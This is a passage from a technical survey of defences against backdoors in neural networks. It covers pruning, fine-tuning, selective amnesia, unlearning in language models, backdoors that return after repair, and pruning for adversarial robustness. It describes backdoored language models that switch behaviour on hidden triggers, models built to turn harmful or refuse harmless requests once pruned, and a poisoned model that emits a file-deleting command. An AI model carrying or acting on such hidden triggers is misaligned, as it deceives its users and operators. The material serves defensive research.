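Newer methods use other criteria to choose neurons. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* introduces a method that makes a copy of the network unlearn the clean data and then recovers its performance on the same data, which exposes the backdoor neurons. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for filters whose weights are large relative to their usefulness on clean data, since the extra weight may serve a backdoor. They compared the methods on 12 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 1% of the training data for the repair. The table shows averages over six attacks.

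| Method | What it removes | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 97% | 90% |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons with little activity on clean data | 89% | 81% |
| ANP | Neurons sensitive to small changes in their weights | 16% | 83% |
| Reconstructive pruning | Neurons exposed by unlearning and recovery | 6% | 87% |
| Magnitude-based pruning | Filters too large for their use on clean data | 4% | 89% |

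Across ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 60% after fine-pruning and 14% after adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). One attack still succeeded 77% of the time after ANP.

This ranking comes from the inventors of the method in the table's last row, just as ANP came out ahead in its own inventors' tests. Results also depend heavily on the implementation. Using fine-pruning against the *BadNets* attack on ResNet-18 with 1% of CIFAR-10, Wu and Wang got an ASR of 5.3% and an accuracy of 92.2%, while Li and colleagues got 25.3% and 81.5%. The evidence supports the conclusion that activity alone is a weak criterion for pruning, but not a precise ranking of the newer methods.

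Li and colleagues pruned filters one at a time and measured the effect on clean inputs and on inputs marked with the backdoor trigger. Some filters mattered only for clean inputs, some only for the backdoor, and some for neither. Others, which they call hybrid filters, mattered for both, so no criterion can perfectly separate the neurons behind the backdoor from those the model needs for clean inputs. Removing a hybrid filter weakens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so the defender has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

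To decide how many neurons to prune, a defender can stop at a set loss of accuracy (as in fine-pruning), remove a fixed share of the neurons, or remove every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. A fixed share transfers poorly between network designs. In Wu and Wang's tests, ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after they had pruned 5% of its neurons, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost much of its accuracy when they pruned more than 5%. Mask thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four designs they tried, although MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller ε.

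The number of neurons pruned is also a poor measure of how thorough a repair was. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer left an attack success rate of 0.4% and an accuracy of 99.0%, while pruning 150 neurons in a later layer left them at 4.4% and 92.5%.

Defenders don't know the trigger, so they can't choose these settings by measuring its attack success rate. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a known backdoor in a model of their own and adjust the settings until the method removes it. Settings chosen against *BadNets* also worked against Wu and Wang's blended trigger. This is a sensible starting point, but it can't show that the settings will work against a very different kind of attack.

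Having too little clean data mainly lowers the pruned model's accuracy, because the method identifies less reliably which neurons matter for ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues' method sometimes lowered the attack success rate below 5% with only 50 images, but it needed about 500 to keep the loss of accuracy under three percentage points.

The method also worked less well when the attacker poisoned fewer images. When the *BadNets* attack used 2,500 poisoned images, the method left an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy. With 250 poisoned images, it left an ASR of 10.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. For a variant that makes the model label each class as the next one, the ASR fell only from 63.5% to 44.4% with 250 poisoned images. Tests on heavily poisoned models may therefore overstate how well pruning works against an attacker who poisons fewer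 images.

### Where pruning has failed

Pruning does little against natural backdoors, as Tao and colleagues found, and it has also failed against several kinds of planted backdoor.

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise attacks in internet traffic. The backdoor's trigger was a slight irregularity in the packet headers, which made the networks classify malicious traffic as harmless. The networks had five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each and no convolutional layers. Even with a clean dataset a quarter of the size of the training set, pruning the least active neurons in the first layer, the last layer or all layers did not remove the backdoor.

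They then tested several explanations. They measured how often each neuron was active instead of how strongly, examined the effect of dropout, a training technique, and reversed the backdoor so that it made harmless traffic look malicious. None of this helped. When they compared each neuron's activity with the presence of the trigger, they found that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Fine-tuning lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and took more work than training a new model. Fine-pruning had a noticeable effect only when they pruned the first layer, mainly on one of the two datasets, and they judged it unreliable.

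Pruning worked better on random forests, in which each input ends up at one "leaf" of every decision tree. Bachl and colleagues removed the leaves that clean data used least. On one dataset, this nearly eliminated the backdoor, and accuracy was still above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On the other, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time, probably because some ordinary traffic had the same irregularity that triggered the backdoor.

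In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors into models by editing their weights by hand. They then applied fine-pruning and allowed accuracy to fall by 5%, but the attack success rate stayed at 81% or higher.

The backdoors' survival is harder to attribute to direct editing because fine-pruning also failed on the ordinary poisoned models in the same test. On pictures of house numbers, the edited backdoors survived better, with an ASR of 89–96% against 69–80% for the poisoned ones, but on CIFAR-10 the poisoned backdoors survived better, at 93–98% against 81–90%. The result therefore reflects the weakness of the defence as much as the strength of the new attack.

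Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, tested an attack on ImageNet that has a separate, almost invisible trigger for each of 1,000 classes. They poisoned the training images at three rates, from 0.16% to 0.62%. Fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate by 7.8 percentage points at the lowest poisoning rate and by 3.6 points at each of the others, leaving it between 65.2% and 87.7%. Fine-tuning and another repair method did about equally badly. Across the three methods and three poisoning rates, five of the nine reductions were below 5 points and none was above 7.8.

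Lin and colleagues limited the loss of clean accuracy to 2% and used 1% of the dataset for the repairs, about 13 images per class. Wu and Wang used 500 images, or 50 per class. A defender with more data or a looser limit on accuracy loss might remove more of the backdoor. Lin and colleagues also did not test ANP or the newer criteria, so their result does not show that every form of pruning would fail.

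### Language models

Most language models use attention heads, units that control how strongly each token influences the processing of other tokens. A defender can prune whole heads, as well as neurons or single weights. Pruning heads would work well if the backdoor relied on heads that served no other purpose.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted a harmless backdoor in each during the original training, so that a sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

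To find the heads involved, the researchers gave a model a text with a fake trigger, replaced the output of each head in turn with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of a continuation in the other language. They then did the same without any trigger, comparing English texts with texts in the other language, to find the heads that normally carry information about the language. This gave two lists, each with the ten most important heads.

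They measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that between three and six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary language. Two lists of ten that share three heads have an index of 3/17 = 0.18, and two that share six have an index of 6/14 = 0.43. Random lists would average below 0.01.

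These heads resemble neuron F in the example. Pruning by low activity would probably miss them if the clean data included the relevant language, because they are also active on ordinary text in that language. Removing them could make the model worse at that language. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text. For French, the two larger models showed no clear effect, perhaps because their training data contained so much French. Lasnier and colleagues warn that simply removing such heads could harm general abilities, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors share heads in the same way.

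A backdoor can depend on a small part of a model that ordinary behaviour also uses. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that, in one poisoned language model, disabling attention heads in two layers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) the most. This suggests where the backdoor operates in that model, but a defender would also need to know what else those heads do before pruning them.

#### Tests of pruning as a defence

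The most direct test of head pruning, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025), tried six ways of choosing which heads to remove from BERT, a small, older language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the other was a writing style, such as that of the Bible. Like fine-pruning, the main procedure removed the least important heads until accuracy fell below a threshold and then fine-tuned the model. The researchers measured the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model classified as positive.

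| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method for that trigger | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Raising the learning rate alone, which makes each training step larger, produced most of the gain that pruning showed over ordinary fine-tuning. Pruning's remaining advantage was 1.7 points for one trigger and 0.1 for the other, less than the almost 4-point variation between runs at the higher learning rate. The best pruning method also differed between the triggers, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to choose.

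Chapagain and colleagues found that lowering the accuracy threshold from 95% to 85% reduced the flip rate without much loss of accuracy, but the model still classified more than a quarter of the negative reviews containing a trigger as positive. Some of these may be ordinary errors, because the triggers require rewriting the whole review, and the researchers did not report how often a clean model misclassifies the rewritten reviews.

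A backdoor may be harder to remove by pruning attention heads when its trigger is a property of the whole sentence instead of a single word. According to *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), attention is more dispersed with sentence-level triggers. No single token's influence then identifies the heads to remove.

Pruning can destroy useful abilities in larger models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares defences by the share of programming problems that a model solves afterwards. Averaged over four backdoors, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 49.0% of the problems before any defence, 2.2% after standard pruning, and 47.6% after the paper's proposed method, which prunes selected neurons. These scores measure the model's usefulness, not the removal of the backdoor. A low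 attack success rate after pruning could therefore simply mean that the model no longer does anything well.

Several comparisons use Wanda, a pruning method designed to make language models smaller. It scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the inputs it receives from sample text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a collection of standard tests, includes Wanda as a defence and removes four out of every eight neighbouring weights. *Lethe* (2025) uses it for comparison and removes half of all weights. Like fine-pruning, this defence is based on the idea that a backdoor may sit in parts of the model that ordinary text hardly uses. Both methods fail if the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour.

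### Harmful behaviour that appears after pruning

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless but becomes dangerous when someone prunes it. They tested five models with three pruning methods, including Wanda, available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Before pruning, the models performed much like ordinary ones on ability and safety tests. Afterwards, depending on the attacker's goal, they gave harmful answers in up to 95.7% of cases, refused harmless requests in up to 98.7%, or inserted content the attacker chose in up to 99.5%. The attacker did not need to know which of the three methods the user would choose.

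Here, pruning itself acts as the trigger. Searching the original model for triggers may find nothing, because no input produces the harmful behaviour before pruning. This matters to companies that prune to save memory and to defenders who prune to remove a suspected backdoor. A supplier's tests of the full model are weak evidence of how a pruned copy will behave.

The defender therefore has to test the pruned model in the form in which it will run. The behaviour needs no special input after pruning, so ordinary requests can reveal it if the tests cover refusals, harmful answers and unwanted content as well as accuracy. Changing the pruning method or the share of weights removed produces a different model, which needs its own tests.

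## Removing a backdoor by retraining or replacing weights

When a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs also activate, retraining can change what those neurons do, whereas pruning can only keep or remove them. Retraining also takes much less computation than training a new model, since the defender keeps most of what the suspect model has learned. But an attacker may have shaped the weights it starts from, and traces of the backdoor can survive in them.

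### Plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, since the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a second model. But a backdoored model already classifies nearly all clean examples correctly. Its loss on them is close to zero, so training barely changes the weights, including those that produce the backdoor.

Fine-tuning is least reliable when the attacker poisoned few examples. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) introduces a method for this case, feature shift tuning, and compares two versions of an attack that blends a trigger into the whole picture. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the network's internal features for images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, and retraining the final layer was enough to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. At 1%, the features of images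 with and without the trigger overlapped, and retraining the final layer no longer worked.

Two variants of fine-tuning aim to remove the backdoor by changing the network's learned features. The first gives the final layer new random weights, freezes it and trains only the earlier layers, which then have to adapt to it. The second also randomizes the final layer but trains the whole network. Compared with earlier fine-tuning, the first lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 77.7% and the second by 35.6%.

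### Distillation and trigger unlearning

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Neural attention distillation (NAD) makes both from the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes a copy on clean data to produce the teacher, then trains the original, as the student, to match the teacher's internal activations as well as the correct labels. According to Reese and colleagues, this takes about 5% of the clean training data. If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the teacher, the student may learn it too.

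A defender who has recovered a trigger can make the network unlearn it by adding the trigger to clean inputs, keeping their correct labels and training on the result. How well this works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the real one. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested the method in *Selective Amnesia*, using triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse. It worked well on road signs, but on handwritten digits it failed completely for two of four networks when the trigger was a reflection of another picture. Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers, but a reflection can cover the whole image.

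Zhu and colleagues measured success with a score that they also call Fidelity, but it differs from the TrojAI score of that name:

$$\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Their formula leaves out the ASR before the repair, so an untouched model with an accuracy of 0.92 and an ASR of 0.40 would score 0.57, compared with zero under TrojAI's formula. The table shows their results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with the amount of clean data given relative to the size of the training set. SEAM is their own method.

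| Clean data | Fine-tuning the last two layers | NAD | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 81% | 96% |
| 1% | – | 56% | 89% |
| 0.1% | – | 19% | 85% |

### Selective amnesia (SEAM)

SEAM makes the model forget everything it can do, then teaches it the ordinary task again. The defender needs two separate sets of clean data and takes these steps:

1. Give each example in the first set a random wrong label and train the model on them. Draw new wrong labels for every pass through the data.
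2. After each pass, measure accuracy against the correct labels. With ten classes, stop once it falls below 20%. This usually takes fewer than ten passes.
3. Train the model on the second set with correct labels until it regains 97% of its original accuracy, for at most 100 passes.

In most tests, the first set was 0.1% of the size of the training data and the second was 10%.

Zhu and colleagues explain the method with an approximation that treats a network as linear in its weights. Training on inputs *X* with labels *y* then changes the network's output for any input *x* by about

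$$\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^\top\big[\phi(X)\phi(X)^\top + \lambda I\big]^{-1}\big(y - f(X)\big)$$

Here *f* is the network before this training, φ describes how its output responds to changes in its weights, λ is a small constant and *I* is the identity matrix. The last factor is the gap between the labels and the network's current answers. This gap is nearly zero in plain fine-tuning, but random wrong labels make it as large as possible, which changes the output for all inputs, including those with a trigger the defender has never seen.

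The product φ(*x*)φ(*X*)ᵀ measures how similar *x* is to the training inputs, as the network represents them. This similarity is why the backdoor should not return in step 3. Clean inputs resemble the recovery data, so the network relearns the correct answers for them. Inputs with the trigger resemble it less, and the data does not train the network to give the attacker's answer for them.

Zhu and colleagues tested SEAM on 24 backdoored image classifiers. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to at most 3.7%, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percentage points. Most repairs took no more than 12 minutes. The early layers changed little during the forgetting phase, which helps explain the speed. A CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch on 10% of the data reached 72% accuracy, compared with 91% for a repaired one.

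On models from five TrojAI rounds, SEAM used about 0.1% as much clean data as the original training. It took less than a minute per model and scored about 87–93% on the researchers' version of Fidelity, while fine-pruning took over half an hour and scored 63–73%. With more data, SEAM's advantage could disappear. On road signs with reflection triggers, fine-pruning did better than SEAM on all four network designs.

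SEAM is weaker when the explanation for why it works does not apply. One attack trains the network to represent images with and without the trigger alike, and its attack success rate was still about 22% after SEAM. Natural backdoors still worked 43–60% of the time after SEAM. An attacker who controls the training could also build a model from two separate networks, one of them only for the backdoor, although this unusual design would be easy to notice.

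The recovery data must be clean. In one test with 5,000 images, a single image with the trigger lowered the average score from 98% to 95%, and 50 such images lowered it to 65%.

### Replacing and merging layers

A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, developed ETF-FT, which replaces the final layer. In a well-trained classifier, the weight vectors for the classes tend to form a symmetrical arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). The vectors have equal lengths, and the angle between any two is the same and as wide as possible. For *K* classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(*K* − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes. The team found that backdoors disturb this symmetry.

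The defender overwrites the final layer with a randomly generated arrangement of this kind, freezes it and fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean dataset. This gives the attacker's class a new direction, and the earlier layers learn to map inputs to it from clean examples only. Reese and colleagues write that the method works on many designs, including transformers, and that the clean data need not come from the original training set. A similar variant in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* gives some independent support for the idea.

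The same team's MergeGuard merges neighbouring layers. Two layers normally have a non-linear function between them. If training makes that function linear, one layer can do the work of both:

$$W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The aim is to remove the neurons that the backdoor uses while preserving performance on the ordinary task. Reese and colleagues report that MergeGuard runs up to 17.7 times as fast as other methods and removes up to 15% of a transformer's parameters without loss of accuracy. They do not give an attack success rate for either MergeGuard or ETF-FT, so these figures provide little evidence about security.

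A defender can merge several fine-tuned versions of the same base model by averaging their weights. This can dilute a backdoor that only one version contains, but not one that they all inherited from the base.

### TrojAI's mitigation results

In the programme's image round, simple weight pruning had a Fidelity of 0.52. It reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 0.71 in backdoored models and 0.51 in clean ones, so applying it as a precaution would have badly damaged many clean models.

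The best result reported for this round came from a method that does not change the model's weights. A separate network compares the model's activations for each input with those for 300 reference images, then corrects the input's activations before the model produces its output. Reese and colleagues give the method's Fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The team trained the network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, a collection few defenders would have.

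Results for large language models were much worse. The table shows three of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024, with MMLU as the measure of general ability.

| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Fidelity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Second-highest Fidelity | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Lowest ASR | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Even in the top entry, the triggers worked about two-thirds of the time. The entry with the lowest ASR had an MMLU score no better than guessing among four options. The Fidelity scores may also overstate how well the repairs worked. For clean models, the programme set the formula's term for the fall in ASR to 1, so a method can earn credit by leaving clean models unharmed.

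Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still unsolved. Repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender cannot be certain that no part of the backdoor remains.

### Backdoors that return

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a low attack success rate (ASR) means that a backdoor is gone. They repaired image classifiers with five methods, then trained each repaired model for five passes on 1,000 images. A few of these images contained the trigger and the attacker's label. There were fewer than 1% as many of them as in the original attack, which would be fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

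The backdoor quickly returned under further training after all five repairs. Models repaired by ANP regained an attack success rate of about 82% on average, and those repaired by feature shift tuning about 85%. Clean models that received the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have retained part of it.

Fine-tuning a model on images with the real trigger and correct labels was the one repair that kept the attack success rate (ASR) low after the extra training. Defenders rarely have the real trigger, but this result shows that lasting removal is possible.

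The difference seems to lie in how far a repair moves the model. Min and colleagues examined the models on a straight line between the repaired and backdoored weights:

$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w_{\text{repaired}} + t\,w_{\text{backdoored}}$$

Most repairs leave the model's weights close to a region where the backdoor works, so a little training can push the model back into it. Unlearning the real trigger moves the model further away. The researchers propose path-aware minimisation, which imitates this with a reconstructed trigger and computes each training step at a point between the backdoored and repaired models. They report that it keeps the attack success rate (ASR) low after the same retraining attack.

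In these tests the backdoor returned because the later training data contained poisoned examples. The tests don't show that the backdoor would return after training on clean data alone. SEAM has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM disables a backdoor without erasing every trace, and that an attacker can revive the backdoor by poisoning more than 4% of the data for later fine-tuning.

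Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model's weights. They trained a small network to slightly alter each marked image so that the repaired model's output would match the retrained model's. Their first version also caused errors in clean models, probably because it was producing ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty to prevent this.

### Unlearning in language models

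A language model's owner may suspect a backdoor but have no candidate trigger to unlearn. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether unlearning one known backdoor also removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The eight backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences.

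To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary texts, kept the normal continuation and trained the model for 20 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. The same training without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the case-changing backdoors also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived unless unlearning targeted them. Microsoft's trigger scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, so it could complement unlearning.

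The researchers also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every part of the model on inputs with a given trigger. If $\bar d_i$ and $\bar d_j$ list these changes for two removals, the distance between them is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \lVert \bar d_i - \bar d_j \rVert_1$$

Removing one backdoor was more likely to suppress a second when the resulting changes were close to those from removing the second directly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the two sets of changes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the second backdoor's remaining attack success rate (ASR). But a defender can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires the backdoor's trigger.

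Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then unlearn them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. In support of this, unlearning a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had later added to the Gaperon models weakened the French and German backdoors the models had acquired during pretraining. But all the triggers had the same form, so the models may have just learned to ignore three strange words in a row.

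A test on a different kind of model contradicts the idea that unlearning a planted backdoor also removes the attacker's. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) concerns a poisoned search model that finds documents for an AI agent. The defender planted a new backdoor that worked every time, then unlearned it until it never worked, but the original backdoor persisted. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples did not remove the original either, even after pruning 30% of the weights. The suggested defence therefore can't yet serve as a general precaution, and removing the planted backdoor doesn't prove that the attacker's is gone.

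Many repairs for language models also need a clean model for comparison. Li and Kim (2026) propose a repair that needs neither a clean model nor prior knowledge of the backdoor, but Bouger and colleagues list it among the computationally expensive methods.

#### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many at once. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, developed UNMASK, a repair for these models that also needs no clean reference. In one of their poisoned models, the word "Please" in a request could make the model output a command that deletes files.

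UNMASK first looks for the trigger in a user's prompt. It blanks out one token at a time and measures how much the predicted answer changes. It also checks whether the surrounding words make the token more likely, as they usually do for an ordinary word. A token that strongly affects the answer but doesn't fit its context is a likely trigger.

For the repair, a frozen copy of the poisoned model serves as the teacher. The teacher sees a clean prompt *x*, and the student sees it both with and without the suspected trigger *t*. Training minimises

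$$D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,p_{\text{student}}(x+t)\big) + \beta D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x),\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where *D* measures the difference between two sets of predictions and β balances the two terms. The left-hand term trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the right-hand term preserves its ordinary behaviour. The poisoned model can act as teacher because it behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

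The repair used 512 unlabelled prompts and 600 training steps. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rating went from 3.57 to 3.56, but in one case the rating fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

These results are much better than those on the TrojAI leaderboard, but UNMASK has the advantage of searching a prompt that contains the trigger. It therefore suits an operator who monitors a running model. A buyer who has only clean prompts could not use it to find a trigger to unlearn.

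### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

None of these repairs comes with a proof that the backdoor is gone. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that such a proof is possible in some cases, even if nobody can detect the backdoor. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without the need to see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose that the true function *f* is linear, so that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). The model $\tilde f$ is right on most inputs but may have a backdoor at *x*\*, the input the defender cares about. Instead of relying on the model's answer for *x*\*, the defender draws a random shift *r* and calculates

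$$\tilde f(x^* + r) - \tilde f(r)$$

If the model answers both queries correctly, the result is *f*(*x*\*) + *f*(*r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*\*). The defender repeats this with new shifts and takes the most common result.

In this invented example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the true function multiplies by 7 and takes the remainder after division by 101. The correct answer for 20 is 39, but a backdoor makes the model return 0. The model is also wrong at 30, where it returns 60 instead of 8.

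| Shift *r* | 20 + *r* | Answer for 20 + *r* | Answer for *r* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 86 | 47 | 39 |
| 90 | 9 (110 − 101) | 63 | 24 | 39 |
| 30 | 50 | 47 | 60 (wrong) | 88 (−13 + 101) |

The most common result is 39, and the defender gets it without learning that the model had a backdoor at input 20. If the model is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, a random query hits one of them about 5% of the time, so a pair of queries gives a wrong result at most 10% of the time. With 15 pairs, the chance that most of them give wrong results is about 1 in 30,000.

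This is harder with real data, because adding a random shift to an ordinary input may produce a very unusual one, on which the model may be inaccurate. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose the queries together so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input. Querying only points close to *x*\* would be unsafe, because an attacker could corrupt the model's outputs on all of them.

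The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The correct answers closely follow a function of a known type, such as a linear function or a polynomial.
- The model is accurate on average, which the defender can test.
- The attacker may control the model and choose *x*\*, but does not control the correct answers or how ordinary inputs are distributed.

Some error remains after the correction, because if each of the model's two answers is off by up to 0.1, their difference can be off by 0.2. The defender may also be unlucky with the random queries. For functions with numerical outputs, the theorems guarantee that the corrected answer is within a stated tolerance of an answer that does not depend on the backdoor, which is accurate on average but may still be wrong for a particular input.

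This linear method corrects one answer at a time, so every input requires several queries and the weights don't change. For some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can produce an entire clean model instead. In both cases the defender needs only the model's outputs.

No one knows a comparable rule for the correct labels of photographs or the correct answers to questions in ordinary language, so the method can't yet repair the models that most defenders worry about. When the true function is simple, a defender might also be able to learn it from new data, and the correction is then useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning the function again. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

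## Pruning and resistance to adversarial examples

Pruning also affects how a network responds to adversarial examples. The term covers three practices here. Ordinary pruning makes a network smaller, and any change in robustness is a side effect. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random each time the network runs. Adversarial pruning shrinks a network and is designed to preserve the robustness that comes from adversarial training.

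### Why a smaller network might be more robust

An adversarial example works because many tiny changes to the input add up, so a network with fewer weights might be harder to attack. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) developed this idea mathematically in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of one weighted sum, an attacker who can change each input value by at most ε can shift that sum by at most ε times the total size of the weights. With two weights of size 1 and 100 of size 0.02, the total is 4, and removing the 100 small weights halves the largest possible shift.

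For a deep network, the prediction for an input *x* cannot change as long as a small alteration δ satisfies

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \min_{k \neq \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

Here $g_{\hat y}$ is the score of the predicted class, $g_k$ the score of another class, and $L_k$ the fastest rate at which the gap between them can change near *x*. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper limit on the expected value of $L_k$ falls as the share of zero weights rises. This doesn't prove that pruning makes a network more resistant to adversarial examples, because pruning can also narrow the gap between the scores.

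In experiments on normally trained networks, moderate pruning improved resistance to adversarial examples, but heavy pruning could reduce it, sometimes before accuracy on ordinary images fell. One digit classifier with 99% of its weights removed correctly classified 67.9% of attacked images, compared with 78.9% for the full network. Both figures are for the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps within the allowed limit, can reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to zero.

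In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), a network with 80% of its weights removed did better than an unpruned one on two image datasets, under both one-step and PGD attacks at nearly every strength. But the two networks were also trained differently, so the gain may not come from the pruning.

### Why robustness needs a larger network

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes the opposing argument, that a network needs more capacity to resist adversarial examples. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points on a plane. But if an attacker can move each point by up to ε in each direction, the classifier has to be right about a whole square around every point. The line may cut through some of these squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend, which takes more capacity to represent. In the paper's experiments,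 very small networks adversarially trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task with normal training.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, tested a small digit classifier. After normal training, it scored 98.25% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both, the same as a classifier that labels every image a 1. A network four times as wide could learn to resist the attack. The researchers then shrank the wide network to the size of the small one by combining adversarial training with pruning, and it scored 96.22% on ordinary images and 89.41% under attack.

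The small architecture could therefore represent a robust solution, but adversarial training could not find it when training began with a small network. This is the main reason to train a large network and prune it instead of training a small one.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a defence that needs no retraining. Each time the network runs, the method makes *r* random draws from the activations in each layer and sets those it never draws to zero. In each draw, the probability of picking activation $h_j$ is

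$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

so large activations usually survive. The method then divides each survivor by its chance of surviving, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, which keeps its average value unchanged. Suppose a layer has activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and *r* is 4. The activation of 5 survives 94% of the time and becomes 5.33, while each activation of 1 survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.91. No weights disappear, so the network does not get smaller.

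The randomness gives an attacker a different gradient on every run, and a step based on a single run may point the wrong way. Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients over several runs, but they relied mainly on one-step attacks and noted that attacks with many steps were noisier and took more computation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke the defence with a many-step attack that averaged ten gradients at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% when each colour value could change by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network all ten times it was tried, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%. The randomness had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient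 Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, this is often the main reason defences based on random noise seem robust, and a popular checklist of five warning signs cannot rule it out.

### The objective of adversarial pruning

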